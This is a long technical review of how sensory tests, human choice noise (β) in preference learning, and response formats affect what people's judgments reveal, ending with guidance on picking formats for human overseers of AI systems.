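In a degree-of-difference test, tasters try two samples and rate how different they are. Ennis and Christensen (2014), in *A Thurstonian comparison of the Tetrad and Degree of Difference tests*, calculated that the tetrad test is more powerful and more precise than this rating for differences of the size that matters in consumer research. They add that the rating could still do better if the tetrad test's two additional samples made tasters' judgments much noisier.

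Adaptation can bias answers as well as add noise. In 324 trials, Frijters secretly presented three identical strips. When asked for the strongest, people chose the first strip 43% of the time and the last 20%. When asked for the weakest, they chose the last 44% of the time, because their noses had grown used to the scent by the third strip. Frijters had balanced the order of the samples in the real trials, so this bias could not favour one concentration over another. A panel leader who always served the new recipe last could not have separated the effect of the recipe from the effect of the order.

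### When more cups helped

Most of this research treats extra samples as a drawback, but one large experiment found the opposite. In the specified tetrad, tasters are told which attribute to judge, then pick the two of four samples in which it is stronger. In theory, this is only slightly better than choosing the stronger of two samples. Ennis and Jesionka had therefore argued that nobody should use it, because the noise from two more samples would probably outweigh the gain.

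*Reconsidering the Specified Tetrad Test* (Garcia, Ennis and Prinyawiwatkul, 2013) compared both formats in a large experiment and found that tasters were significantly more sensitive with four samples than with two. If the experiment's estimates are correct, one specified tetrad would detect a difference more reliably than two separate two-sample choices, which use the same number of cups.

That is more than the theory allows if d′ is the same in both formats. Near d′ = 1, the variances in *Thurstonian Scaling for Sensory Discrimination Methods* imply that two separate choices carry about 12% more information about d′ than one specified tetrad. So something about tasting four samples must have made people perceive the difference more clearly. Tasting each product twice may have helped them learn what the difference was. Garcia and colleagues ask for further research before anyone relies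 on the result, but it is a reason not to assume that longer questions always make people's answers noisier.

### One sentence in the instructions

In the two-out-of-five test, tasters receive two samples of one product and three of another and have to separate the groups. Ennis (2013), in *A Thurstonian Analysis of the Two-Out-of-Five Test*, found that it is more powerful than the triangle test but not the tetrad, although a guesser picks the right pair out of ten possible pairs only 10% of the time. Scoring the same answers more leniently would make it more powerful than the tetrad too, if the fifth sample added no noise. The lenient scoring raises the guessing rate to 2/5, according to the documentation for *discrimSS*, the sample-size function in sensR, which means that four of the ten pairs count as right.

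Ennis also warns that the test has almost no power if the instructions simply ask for the two most similar samples, because the three samples of the other product form three pairs, and one of those is usually closer than the pair the taster is supposed to find. This is true however different the products are. If one were lemonade and the other coffee, a taster who followed the instruction literally would pick the right pair only about 24% of the time under the Thurstone model. A panel leader could easily conclude, wrongly, that people can't tell the two drinks apart.

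The same wording is harmless with three samples, because choosing the closest pair leaves only the odd one out. Frijters even recommended it for the triangle test, because people often find all three samples different and are then puzzled when asked to pick the odd one.

Wording also matters when there are four samples. *How task instructions affect performance on the unspecified tetrad test* (2018) describes an experiment in which 1,857 untrained people sorted four colour swatches, A to D, that ran from less to more green. Anyone who sorted them into two groups of two would put A with B and C with D, but B and C were the closest pair, so anyone who looked for the two most similar swatches would pick those. The swatches were easy to tell apart, so a wrong answer showed that the person had misunderstood the task. With four of the five wordings tested, roughly 90% to 95% of people understood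 it. So even with good instructions, perhaps one person in fifteen answers a different question from the one the analyst has in mind, and adding noise to a Thurstone model cannot describe that correctly.

### Ranking, best-worst choice and liking scores

A ranking of five items should reveal more than five comparisons if people are equally careful with both, but a 1987 study of taste tests suggests that they may not be. *Measurement of Discrimination Ability in Taste Tests* compares three ways of testing whether people can distinguish two slightly different versions of a product: repeated paired comparisons, triangle tests and preference rankings. People distinguished them best in repeated paired comparisons and worst in preference rankings.

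The result fits the idea that long lists make people's answers noisier, but the three tasks also differ in what they require, which could also explain it. The result also comes from versions that are nearly the same, which are probably the hardest to keep apart in memory while tasting several samples.

People who did well in the 1987 triangle tests also tended to do well in the paired comparisons, so a consistent preference can serve as evidence that someone tastes a difference. The lack of a consistent preference is weaker evidence that they don't, because someone who tastes the difference clearly but likes both versions equally will choose at random. *Assessing the Bias of Preference, Detection, and Identification Measures of Discrimination Ability*, a follow-up from 1992, therefore compares asking people which of a pair they prefer, which is a named brand, and whether the two are the same.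 Each question can bias the measured ability in a different way.

Placing three products side by side can also change which one people prefer. *Confirmation of odd sample bias in triadic design preference test* describes a bias against the sample least like the other two. Suppose two-thirds of a panel prefer a new lemonade to the old one when they taste one cup of each. If the panel leader instead serves two cups of the old recipe and one of the new, some of the people who preferred the new one may reject it because it stands out. Luce's choice axiom, on which the Plackett-Luce model of rankings depends, rules out this effect.

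Best-worst choice is a compromise between comparing and ranking. People see a small set and name the best and the worst, which gives a full ranking when there are three samples. *Comparison of discriminability of common food acceptance scales for the elderly* (2021) compares it with ranking and with liking scores on five-point and nine-point scales. A hundred elderly and a hundred young adults judged five orange juices. They rated and ranked all five twice, then made best-worst choices from ten sets of three.

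This design gives best-worst choice much more data than ranking. Two rankings of five take ten cups and are worth about 11 comparisons by the Plackett-Luce calculation, while ten rankings of three take 30 cups and are worth about 23. Rankings of five should therefore reveal about 40% more per cup, if people are equally careful in both. Best-worst choice also came last, when people had had the most practice with the juices and perhaps the least appetite for them. A fair test would use the same number of cups for each format and vary the order of the formats.

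Ranking and liking scores can produce similar results when researchers compare them directly, as Kozak and Cliff (2013) found in *Systematic Comparison of Hedonic Ranking and Rating Methods Demonstrates Few Practical Differences*. Some earlier writers had recommended ranking as the best way to tell products apart.

Scores are less reliable at the ends of the scale. Kim, Ennis and O'Mahony (1998), in *A new approach to category scales of intensity II*, calculated d′ from scales with 5, 7, 9 and 15 points. The values generally agreed across scales, except when people gave nearly every sample of a product the same score. This happened most often with the weakest and strongest products and on the shorter scales. If nearly every score for the strongest juice is a five on a five-point scale, the scores have almost no spread, and d′ comes out wrong because it is calculated by dividing by the spread.

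A tasting panel can be smaller if each person repeats the ranking. Carabante, in *Cost-saving Consumer Preference Evaluation of Food Products*, reports that a test for repeated rankings consistently found differences in preference with only 20 panellists, while the classic Friedman test on single rankings needed at least 50. The newer test counts a person's consistency across rankings as evidence of a preference. But if each of the 20 ranks the products twice, they make 40 rankings, so most of the saving is in recruitment. Twenty people also represent a market less well than 50, however consistent each of them is.

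### From cups to long texts and recorded behaviour

The arithmetic of decision rules follows from noisy impressions and what people do with them, not from anything specific to taste, so it should also apply to people who judge essays or videos of a robot. Naming the attribute should help there too. For example, readers can pick the least accurate of three summaries from one impression of each, but to pick the one that is different, they must compare all the distances between them.

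Tasters get identical cups from the same bottle, but the second reader gets summaries that differ in wording, order and emphasis even when the same writer wrote them. These differences may be larger than the one the asker cares about, so odd-one-out questions should work even less well for texts than the 42% suggests.

They also break the conditions for a common scale. ASTM (2020), the standards organisation, has a procedure for converting test results to d′, but it applies only to a single sensory attribute with equal variance in both products. One long report can be better argued but worse sourced than another, and readers who weigh argument and sourcing differently will not agree on what "stronger" means. A d′ from such judgments reflects the readers' priorities as well as their perception.

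Fatigue is only partly a problem for readers. A second essay doesn't numb the reader to the third as a scent does, and readers can go back to check a passage, which Frijters did not allow. Memory limits may be less severe for the same reason. In *The capacity and organization of gustatory working memory*, Lim, Höchenberger and colleagues found that about 20 people could reliably recognise up to three tastes, and that their precision depended on the order of tasting. A reader with four documents open has less to remember, but someone who watches four half-hour recordings has much the same difficulty as the taster, or more.

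For texts, the method behind the 30% figure is therefore more useful than the figure itself. Someone deciding whether readers should sort four answers instead of three can plant known errors in some of the answers, estimate d′ in both formats and see how much the fourth answer lowers it. Reading time matters too, because a fourth long answer adds a third to the reader's work, whereas a fourth sip of lemonade takes a few seconds.

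Naming an attribute is riskier when people are judging something more complex. If the new lemonade is saltier but no sweeter, a taster looking for the sweetest cup will be right only by chance, a third of the time, however obvious the salt is. The DTU script therefore recommends a specified question only to those convinced they know where the difference lies. Similarly, a reader told to look for factual errors may miss a dishonest argument that contains none. Sensory scientists have had some success by having tasters first work out for themselves how the products differ, then look for that difference in the test.

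## How can a person's noise be measured, and what if it is misjudged?

Unlike a tasting panel's test, a person's objective has no answer key. If a commuter picks the quiet road only 60% of the time, she may be careless, or she may barely care which road she takes.

### Why choices alone cannot separate noise from scale

The earlier example of split votes showed that choices depend only on the product of β and the difference in value. A highly rational player with little at stake therefore behaves exactly like an irrational one with a lot at stake, as *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) explains.

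More questions help only if the options differ by an amount whose value the analyst already knows. For the commuter, that amount is travel time. Suppose she picks the quiet road 88% of the time when it is six minutes slower and 50% of the time when it is ten minutes slower. She is indifferent at ten minutes, so w is 10. The four extra minutes reduce the scaled gap from 2 to 0, so β is 0.5 per minute.

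Money can serve the same purpose. In *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025), β multiplies a known difference in payment, so changing the payment shows how steeply a person's choices respond. But this measures noise relative to how much the person cares about money. Small payments may make rich people seem noisier than poor people because the money matters less to them.

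Analysts can also fix the scale by convention. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) requires the weights in a person's objective to add up to one, and Ghosal and colleagues give every objective in their grid experiments the same overall size. Either rule gives a value for β, but only by assuming that everyone cares equally strongly overall, so someone who cares little about any of the attributes will look noisy.

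Skalse and colleagues prove that if β is known, unlimited noisy demonstrations from a person who follows the Boltzmann rule determine the person's objective, except for changes that cannot affect which behaviour is best.

### Calibrating on a known objective

Many researchers simply set β to 1. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that estimating it requires a calibration objective, which the analyst knows in advance. Ghosal and colleagues give the person such an objective, ask for responses that serve it, and choose the β that makes those responses most probable:

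β̂ = argmax over β of [β·V(a) − log Σ exp(β·V(c))]

Here V is the known objective, a is the option the person chose, and the sum again runs over the choice set. With several responses, the analyst adds up the bracketed term across all of them. At the best β, the average value of the person's choices equals the average the model predicts. If the commuter is instructed to consider only saving time, and she picks the faster of two routes four minutes apart 88% of the time, her β is 0.5.

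In simulations, Ghosal and colleagues collected five responses for each of four calibration objectives, then five about an unknown objective. The average error in the fitted β was between 0.048 and 0.060 for demonstrations, comparisons and emergency stops.

Calibrating with comparisons alone can take many answers. Here β multiplies a known difference, just as an attribute's weight did in the design problem, so the best calibration questions are again those with about 92% agreement. Even with these questions, the standard error is about a third of β after 20 answers and 15% of β after 100.

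An analyst can compare how noisy people are without knowing their objective, provided they all have the same one. In *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*, Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2023) ask several people, whom they call teachers, to compare the same pair of options. If one teacher picks the better option 88% of the time and another 73%, their log-odds are about 2 and 1, so the first teacher's β is about twice as large.

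Freedman and colleagues tested the method on simulated teachers with β values of 0.01 and 1 and found a mean squared error of 0.061. They call this accurate, but the typical error is about 0.25, which is 25 times the smaller β.

Some people may give consistently reversed answers, perhaps because they misread the scale. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) describes models that estimate each person's reliability, which can be negative, together with the values of the items. A person who is always wrong is then as useful as one who is always right. But reversing everyone's reliability and every item's value would fit the data equally well, so the analyst needs at least one answer known to be right, or good reason to trust most of the people.

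### Guessing too high and guessing too low

Ghosal and colleagues compared a robot that used a fitted β with one that used β = 1. They measured regret, which is 0 if the robot acts as well as it could with the true objective and 1 if it does no better than acting at random. Using β = 1 led to much higher regret than using the fitted value when the simulated people were noisier than β = 1 implies, and about the same regret when they were less noisy.

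Three propositions are meant to explain this asymmetry, but one of them is too strong. It says that if a person always chooses the best option, no objective makes those choices more probable than the true one does, whatever β the robot assumes. But if w is 7 and the commuter takes a quiet road that is six minutes slower, her choice is more probable under w = 20 than under w = 7 at any positive, finite β. A correct choice is still always at least as probable under the true objective as it would be from random picking, so a robot that assumes too low a β learns in roughly the right direction from a person who makes no mistakes.

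Another proposition is that the robot becomes more confident as its assumed β rises. There are exceptions, but the commuter is a typical case. If w is either 2 or 10 and she once picks a quiet road that is six minutes slower, the robot's probability that w is 10 becomes 60% with an assumed β of 0.1, 88% with 0.5 and 99.97% with 2.

The remaining proposition concerns mistakes. The probability of a mistaken choice under the true objective shrinks exponentially as the assumed β grows, so a robot that assumes too high a β may reject the true objective because of a single mistake.

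Suppose w is 10 and the commuter's true β is 0.1. The system asks her five times to choose between the motorway and a quiet road that is three minutes slower. The quiet road is better by seven minutes if w is 10 and worse by one minute if w is 2. She picks the quiet road four times and the motorway once. With the correct β, these answers favour w = 10 by 2.5 to 1. With an assumed β of 1, they favour w = 2 by 4 to 1, because that β makes even one motorway answer almost impossible for somebody whose w is 10. With more answers, the system will assign ever higher probability to the wrong value, because she picks the motorway a third of the time.

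The opposite error does less damage. If her true β is 1 and the system assumes 0.1, she will almost certainly pick the quiet road all five times. The system then favours w = 10 by 5.5 to 1 when the odds should be about 700 to 1, so it reaches the right answer with too little confidence.

The earlier proof that a learner can assume any β and still find the best behaviour does not apply here, because it holds only if the learner can rescale its values. The system in this example must choose between two fixed values in minutes, and Ghosal and colleagues' robots consider only objectives of the same overall size.

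Underestimating β still has drawbacks. It makes a system ask more questions than it needs, and Ghosal and colleagues found that it made the learned values less accurate, even though the resulting behaviour was about as good. It can also make a robot ask for the wrong kind of response. In one simulation, β was 0.1 for demonstrations, 1 for emergency stops and 10 for comparisons. A robot that assumed 1 for all three underestimated how reliable the comparisons were, and correcting β helped mainly by changing which kind of response it asked for. In another case, demonstrations were the most reliable format, and the robot assumed 10 for every format, which was always too high. Correcting β then helped mainly by changing how the robot interpreted the responses.

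### Fitting noise to people who are biased

Ghosal and colleagues also fitted β to simulated people with systematic biases, which the Boltzmann rule does not describe. Some gave little weight to later rewards, some paid attention mainly to the most intense moments, and others overestimated the chance of good outcomes.

Fitting β reduced regret for demonstrations from the first two groups. For people who were both shortsighted and focused on intense moments, regret was 0.37 when β was set to 1. It fell to 0.11 when β was fitted and to 0.05 when the robot had an exact model of both biases. For optimists, fitting β made almost no difference.

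Part of the reason is that calibration has to carry over from one objective to another. The fitted β for shortsighted people was nearly the same for every objective, but for optimists it varied, so a value measured on one task could be wrong for the next. The Boltzmann rule also could not reproduce the behavior of strong optimists well with any of the objectives tested.

However, a robot with a fitted β can do worse than one with the exact model even when β is stable and the fit is good. This happened with extremely shortsighted people, whose behaviour was about equally consistent with all the objectives and so revealed little about which one they had.

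### A test with seven people

The user study with seven participants tested calibration on real responses. Each participant gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five known objectives. Ghosal and colleagues fitted β to the responses for four of the objectives and used it to infer the fifth, which gave 35 tests.

Fitting β significantly improved what the robot learned from demonstrations (p = 0.02) but not from comparisons (p = 0.34), which people answered almost perfectly. The benefit was clearest when the robot could choose between the two formats (p = 0.0001). These p-values may overstate the certainty, because the 35 tests came from only seven people.

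The study also made calibration easier than it would usually be. The screen listed the points for each tile colour and, for comparisons, how many steps each path spent on each colour, so participants could work out the better path by arithmetic. A person who is good at adding up points may be much less consistent about what they want. Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that it may be hard to get someone to adopt a calibration objective, and suggest estimating β together with the unknown objective instead, which again requires some way to fix the scale.

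### What mistakes reveal

Asking only the person with the highest measured β can lose information, because flawless answers reveal only which of two options is better. Some errors are needed to show how much better it is.

For a fixed difference in value, the Fisher information about that difference is largest when β is such that the person picks the better option 92% of the time. The table shows how many answers an analyst who knows β needs to estimate a difference of four minutes with a standard error of one minute.

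| β per minute | Picks the better route | Answers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 60% | 416 |
| 0.5 | 88% | 38 |
| 0.6 | 92% | 36 |
| 1 | 98% | 57 |
| 2 | 99.97% | 746 |

The most consistent commuter in the table reveals less about the size of the difference than the one who is almost guessing, but only because the question is fixed. If the asker can slow the better route until the two are nearly tied, the information in each answer becomes β²/4, which keeps growing with β. The commuter with a β of 2 then needs only about one answer, while the one with a β of 0.1 still needs 400. Noise is therefore useful when the asker cannot adjust the options, but a well-chosen question works much better when they can.

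### When a less reliable teacher is worth asking

Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023), in *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*, studied a learner that knows each teacher's β and picks the teacher whose next answer should improve its estimate most. A high β is best if the learner does not know which of two options is better, or is very uncertain about the difference between them. Once the learner is fairly sure which is better and has narrowed the range of possible differences, a lower β can be more informative.

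In a simulation, 21 teachers with β spaced evenly from 0 to 4 compared random pairs of restaurants. The learner used their answers to estimate how much cleanliness, vegan food and spiciness mattered. After 100 questions, its estimates were more accurate when it chose which teacher to ask each time than when it always asked the teacher with the highest β, always asked the one with a β of 1, or picked a teacher at random. As the learner became more certain, it chose teachers with lower β.

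Even the less reliable teachers in this simulation were very reliable by human standards. With the ranges that Barnett and colleagues used, two random restaurants differ in value by a little over 20 units on average. At that gap, a teacher with a β of 0.2, the lowest value above zero, picks the better restaurant about 99% of the time. The learner also couldn't choose which restaurants the teachers compared. The result is a reason to avoid teachers who never err on the available questions, but it doesn't justify looking for careless ones.

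Freedman and colleagues describe a decision that depends on the size of a difference. A system recommends conferences to a student who values application papers at 8, benchmark papers at 5 and theory papers at 1. The first conference has 80% application papers and 20% theory papers, for an average of 6.6. The second has 20% application papers and 80% benchmark papers, for an average of 5.6. If the student valued application papers at only 6, the order of the three types would be the same, but the averages would be 5.0 and 5.2, and the second conference would be better.

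The system can consult three professors, with β values of 0, 0.01 and 50. The professor with a β of 50 always prefers application papers to benchmark papers, whether application papers are worth 8 or 6, so those answers don't show how large the gap in value is. Freedman and colleagues therefore note that the professor with a β of 0.01 will sometimes be more informative. This is true in principle, but that professor picks the better type only 50.7% of the time when the gap is 3 and 50.2% when it is 1. Estimating the gap with a standard error of one point would take about 40,000 of that professor's answers, and each simulation had only 1,000 steps.

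In those simulations, a system that planned when and whom to ask earned the most value for the student. It did better than a version that could not choose the professor and often wasted questions on the one who answered at random. It also did better than systems that asked for a fixed period and then stopped, but those systems could consult only the professor with a β of 0.01. The experiment supports choosing teachers, but it provides little evidence about whether choosing noisy ones helps.

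A more ordinary reason to ask a less reliable teacher is that it costs less. When two options are nearly tied, the information from a comparison grows with the square of β, so a teacher with half the β is better value only if it costs less than a quarter as much. Freedman and colleagues apply their method to a simulated vaccine trial in which the teachers are tests for COVID-19. They assign a symptom survey a price of $1.20 and a β of 0.36, and a laboratory test a price of $62 and a β of 2.54. The laboratory test gives about 50 times as much information about a near tie and costs about 52 times as much, so the two are almost equally good value.

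They also warn that estimates of β may correlate with seniority, education or cultural background. A system that uses these estimates to decide whom to ask could then stop asking people from some groups. This is especially likely if the system assumes that everyone shares one objective, because people who want something different from the majority will look unreliable.

### Noise that depends on the options

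A single β per person also assumes that the person is equally noisy about everything. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) lets the noise vary between prompts, but the problem of scale then returns for each one.

Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether it matters which comparisons are mislabeled. They trained simulated walking and running robots on comparisons and reversed between 10% and 40% of the labels. In some runs the errors were spread at random. In others they fell on pairs with similar movements, pairs with very different joint forces, or pairs that the robot's current reward model rated as nearly tied. They trained the robots with RIME, a method that filters or reverses labels that conflict with the reward model.

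With 10% of labels wrong, robots performed worse with the concentrated errors than with random errors in 83% of cases. For the running robot with 30% wrong, the average score was 473 with random errors and 182 when the errors fell on apparent ties. RIME has trouble with these errors because the reward model has no strong prediction for them to contradict. But for one of the walking robots, errors on apparent ties did no more harm than random errors at the same rate.

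These errors were harsher than ordinary noise because Li and colleagues reversed every label below a certain predicted gap, whereas a person who cannot tell two options apart still picks the better one half the time. RIME also did better than their summary suggests. They report that it failed to come first among four methods in 94% of cases for the running robot, and in 63% and 56% for the two walking robots. A method chosen at random would fail to come first 75% of the time, and RIME did worse than that only for the running robot.

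Errors can also do little harm when they fall mostly on pairs that are hard to tell apart. Li and colleagues had a small vision-language model judge pairs of images from a task in which a cart balances a pole. It was wrong 46% of the time, mostly on images that looked alike. Training on its labels gave a score of −201, compared with −2,237 when the same share of labels was wrong at random (scores closer to zero are better). Judged by its average error rate alone, the model would have seemed almost useless, although it could judge the clear cases.

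Calibration should therefore use pairs that resemble the real ones and include gaps of several sizes. If the commuter's β is 0.5, she should pick the faster of two routes 73% of the time when they are two minutes apart and 98% of the time when they are eight minutes apart. If she picks it only 88% of the time at eight minutes, a single β does not fit her choices, and the analyst should allow for lapses or for noise that grows with the gap.

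### Changing the person or the question

Some apparent noise comes from a wrong assumption about what people are judging, as when tasters look for the odd cup but the analyst thinks they are looking for the sweetest. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tried to get people to answer the way the model assumes, instead of changing the model.

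Participants compared short paths taken by a delivery vehicle that loses a point for every move, gains one for each coin and gains 50 at its destination. One path might collect coins while another makes better progress towards the destination. Someone who adds up the points earned so far prefers the first, but someone who judges how good the decisions were prefers the second. An analyst who assumes the wrong rule will mistake consistent answers for errors.

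The researchers showed some people the relevant score for each path, trained others to calculate it, and changed only the question for others. "Which path do you prefer?" became "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" They then checked how well the intended rule predicted the answers. They scaled the rewards to get the best fit, which amounts to fitting β, so a wrong β cannot explain the differences.

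| Change | Rule | People given the change | Answers fitted the rule better? | Learned objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the score | Points so far | 39 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Better |
| | Quality of decisions | 43 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Better |
| Training | Points so far | 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Worse |
| | Quality of decisions | 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Better |
| Training on a different task | Points so far | 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Better |
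| | Quality of decisions | 10 | No | Better |
| New question | Points so far | 9 | Yes (p < 0.05) | Better |
| | Quality of decisions | 9 | Slightly, not significant | Better |

Showing the score is only a proof of concept, because the asker has to know the objective to calculate the score. Training is more practical, but people who learned to judge decisions on one task did not apply the rule more closely on another. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that the calculation tired them. There was also less room to improve, because people without training already tended to judge paths by the quality of decisions. The p-values probably overstate the certainty, because the tests compared individual answers, which often came from only nine or ten people per group.

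People trained to add up points followed that rule closely, but the robot learned a worse objective from their answers than from untrained people's. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the rule itself, because several objectives can be equally consistent with answers that follow it.

Rewording a question is easy, but the effect is hard to predict. In a version of the task where tunnels moved the vehicle to random places, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to make people consider both the points earned and where the vehicle ended up. The answers did not fit a rule combining the two significantly better, but they did fit the rule about the quality of decisions significantly better, which the researchers had not intended. Anyone who rewords a question should therefore test it on a task with a known objective before using it to learn an unknown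 one.

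## Which format should an overseer of AI systems choose?

A test with a known objective shows how noisy a person's answers are in one format. An overseer, meaning somebody whose answers train or check an AI system, also needs to know how long each kind of answer takes and how much it reveals about the question that has to be settled. Together, these suggest a procedure:

1. Name the unknown that matters, such as whether a model's legal summaries omit important facts, and count only information about that unknown.
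2. Test the overseers on items with known answers. Have them do some of the tasks and judge finished attempts at others, and score the two separately.
3. Time each format, including the time people spend reading.
4. Estimate how much a response in each format would reveal, and divide by the minutes it takes.
5. Start with the best format, and repeat the calculation once the answers have narrowed the unknown.

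The first step is easy to get wrong, as Goldberger and Rudi did with their program for picking the best few items from a pool. Ratings reveal the average value of all the items, which comparisons cannot do, but knowing the average doesn't help anyone choose among them. A program that rewards every reduction in uncertainty will therefore collect too many ratings.

In the second step, the percentage of correct answers can mislead if flawed work is rare. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) had 66 law students check debt-collection cases that a court had decided without hearing from the defendant. One requirement concerned the date of the last payment, and the case failed it in 32 of 204 reviews. Students working alone were right 78% of the time. Somebody who approved every case without reading it would have been right 84%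 of the time but provided no information about which cases were flawed.

The students caught 29 of the 32 defects and raised about 42 false alarms. Before a review, there are 0.63 bits of uncertainty about whether a case has this defect, and their verdicts removed 0.19 bits. Other students, who saw a language model's recommendations with quotations from the case files, caught 31 defects, raised about 23 false alarms and took 34% less time. Their verdicts removed 0.32 bits and provided 2.6 times as much information per minute, although accuracy rose only from 78% to 88%.

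### Information per minute

Suppose the commuter takes ten minutes to give a demonstration and thirty seconds to make a comparison. In the city with 24 routes and β at 3, the demonstration yields 1.55 bits, or 0.155 bits per minute. The first comparison, between opposite motorway routes, yields 0.50 bits, or 1.00 bit per minute, which is about six times the demonstration's rate.

The rate of 0.50 bits per comparison can't hold for the whole ten minutes, because twenty comparisons would then reveal ten bits, and there are only two to learn. If the system keeps repeating the same question, the answers can never reveal more than 1.5 bits in total, which is less than one demonstration reveals, because they don't separate commuters who like scenery from those who dislike it.

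Better questions change the result. The two well-chosen comparisons described earlier yield 1.91 bits in one minute, leaving at most 0.09 bits to learn. A third comparison could therefore yield at most 0.18 bits per minute, compared with 1.9 for the first. It is safer to judge each format by what it would reveal over the whole session than by its first answer.

Thirty seconds is also optimistic for most AI output. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) paid people to check single sentences from AI answers, which took about 2.4 minutes per sentence. If the comparison of motorway routes took more than 3.2 minutes, it would lose its advantage over the ten-minute demonstration.

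### A program that picks the format

*INQUIRE* (Fitzgerald, Koppol and colleagues, 2023) automates this choice for robots. Before each request, the program estimates the expected information gain from a demonstration, a comparison, a correction to one of the robot's movements, and a yes-or-no verdict on a movement. When the program did not account for the burden of each type of request, it requested one demonstration and then almost only comparisons in three of the four simulated tasks. The fourth task did not allow demonstrations, so the program requested 14 to 18 corrections and then comparisons.

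The team then set the cost of a demonstration at 20, a correction at 15, a comparison at 10 and a verdict at 5, and the program asked for more verdicts. However, the program divides information by the logarithm of the cost, so although a demonstration costs four times as much as a verdict, its information is divided by a number only 1.9 times as large.

The result also depends on the units. In seconds, the commuter's demonstration takes 600 and the comparison of motorway routes takes 30, and this rule would choose the demonstration even though the comparison reveals six times as much per minute. In minutes, the rule breaks down because the comparison takes 0.5, which has a negative logarithm. An overseer who cares about time should divide the information gained by the number of minutes.

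On average, INQUIRE learned more accurate objectives than programs limited to one format, and more accurate ones than DemPref when it started with three demonstrations. But the simulated teacher never made a mistake, and INQUIRE assumed a β of 20 for every format. Fitzgerald and colleagues suggest giving each format its own β. The tests in the second step would supply these values.

### Matching the format to the overseer

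Those tests also show which formats an overseer can use. For each of four cases, the table gives a starting point and the source of the evidence.

| The overseer can | Format to try first | Source of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Do the task and judge it | One demonstration, then comparisons | Inferred from robots, mostly simulated |
| Judge it but not do it | Comparisons | People judging AI answers, and robot studies |
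| Judge only parts of it | Separate questions with checkable answers | People checking AI answers and court files |
| Do neither reliably | Debates or critiques, if they pass a test | Small experiments with people, with mixed results |

A programmer who oversees a coding assistant may belong to the first case. The fixes she has already written for her own work are demonstrations that take no extra time, so the assistant's developers should use them before asking her anything. She should then compare the assistant's attempts, and write a new fix only when comparisons are slow to reveal what matters to her. If the attempts take a long time to read, ranking a few at once may be better than comparing pairs, but that advice comes from the theory of rankings rather than tests with overseers.

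### When the overseer can judge but not do

In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) separately tested how well people answer questions and how well they judge answers. The 32 participants, all graduates in China, answered 34% of the questions correctly in an English exam that was too hard for most of them. After reading two answers to each question, both written by the language model Qwen2.5-72B, they chose the correct answer 67% of the time. Judging also took less time, 17 minutes per question instead of 22.

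These people were much better at judging answers than at answering the questions themselves, but the model's own answers were already right 66% of the time. Across two exams and two models, people who judged a pair of answers were 1.6 to 7.0 percentage points more accurate than the model. All four differences favour the people, but none is convincing alone, because with 64 questions per exam the standard error is about six points.

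The gain would probably be smaller on an ordinary mix of questions. Wen and colleagues removed every question that a model always got right, where a judge could not do better than the model, and every question that it always got wrong, where neither answer would have been correct.

In the mathematics exam with the larger model, judging took 25 minutes and answering took 23. An overseer should therefore not assume that a comparison is quick just because the response is a single click.

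### When the overseer can judge only parts

A person who cannot judge a whole answer may still be able to check some of its claims. Worledge and colleagues worked with court staff and legal academics to split each case into seven requirements. Students with an AI assistant were on average 5.3 percentage points more accurate per requirement, and 26% faster, than students without it. If errors on different requirements were independent, a student would get all seven right in 42% of cases without the assistant and in 63% with it.

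Both groups used the same checklist, so the experiment measures how much AI helps with a decision that experts had already split into parts. The evidence that splitting helps is only indirect. Students without the assistant rejected 8 of 11 cases that had a defect serious enough to stop the judgment, whereas the court had rejected none of the 6 such cases in a sample of 92. The checklist may have helped, but the students also had up to ten minutes per case, while court staff spend about four.

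Accuracy also depends on which cases people judge and what help the AI gives them. In the study by Jain and colleagues, an AI fact-checker was right about 87.7% of sentences, compared with 75.1% for the average human rating. But on the 280 of 1,918 sentences where the AI was least confident, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote of people was right 71.3% of the time. Sending only those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, and also showing them the search results and quotations the AI had found raised it to 91.3%. The researchers chose the confidence cutoff using the same sentences, so these gains may be slightly too high.

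When people saw the AI's reasoning and verdict along with the search results and quotations, they did better where the AI was right and worse where it was wrong, with no clear benefit overall. With only the search results and quotations, their accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% where the AI was right and did not fall where it was wrong. The law students benefited from seeing verdicts, probably because their assistant was more accurate than they were on every requirement and its quotations were easy to check. The raters, by contrast, saw verdicts on the sentences where the AI was less accurate than they were.

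Help that works at first can later become harmful. In a later round, when the raters had more practice, they were 82.7% accurate without help. Part of their improvement may have come from working more slowly, since they completed about 13 ratings an hour across that round's experiments, compared with 25 in the first round. The quotations no longer made a difference, and seeing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made the raters less accurate. The fifth step of the procedure should therefore include retesting any AI assistance.

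Splitting an answer into claims and checking each one can take a lot of time. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, a 2026 study of AI fact-checking, three people each checked 1,952 claims from AI answers against web pages, at about three minutes per claim. At that rate, an answer with 20 claims would take one person an hour. In *Counsel* (2026), people reviewed only records of AI agents' work where an AI judge had flagged an error. This saves effort, but people can't find the errors in work that the AI judges passed.

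People also make mistakes on narrow questions. For *Mind2Web 2* (2025), a benchmark for AI search agents, a person checked an automated judge's verdicts against a rubric, a list of separate criteria for a good answer. A developer then examined the disagreements and found that the person was wrong in 27 of them, including one that involved the wrong year. The "known" answers in a test of overseers therefore also need a second check.

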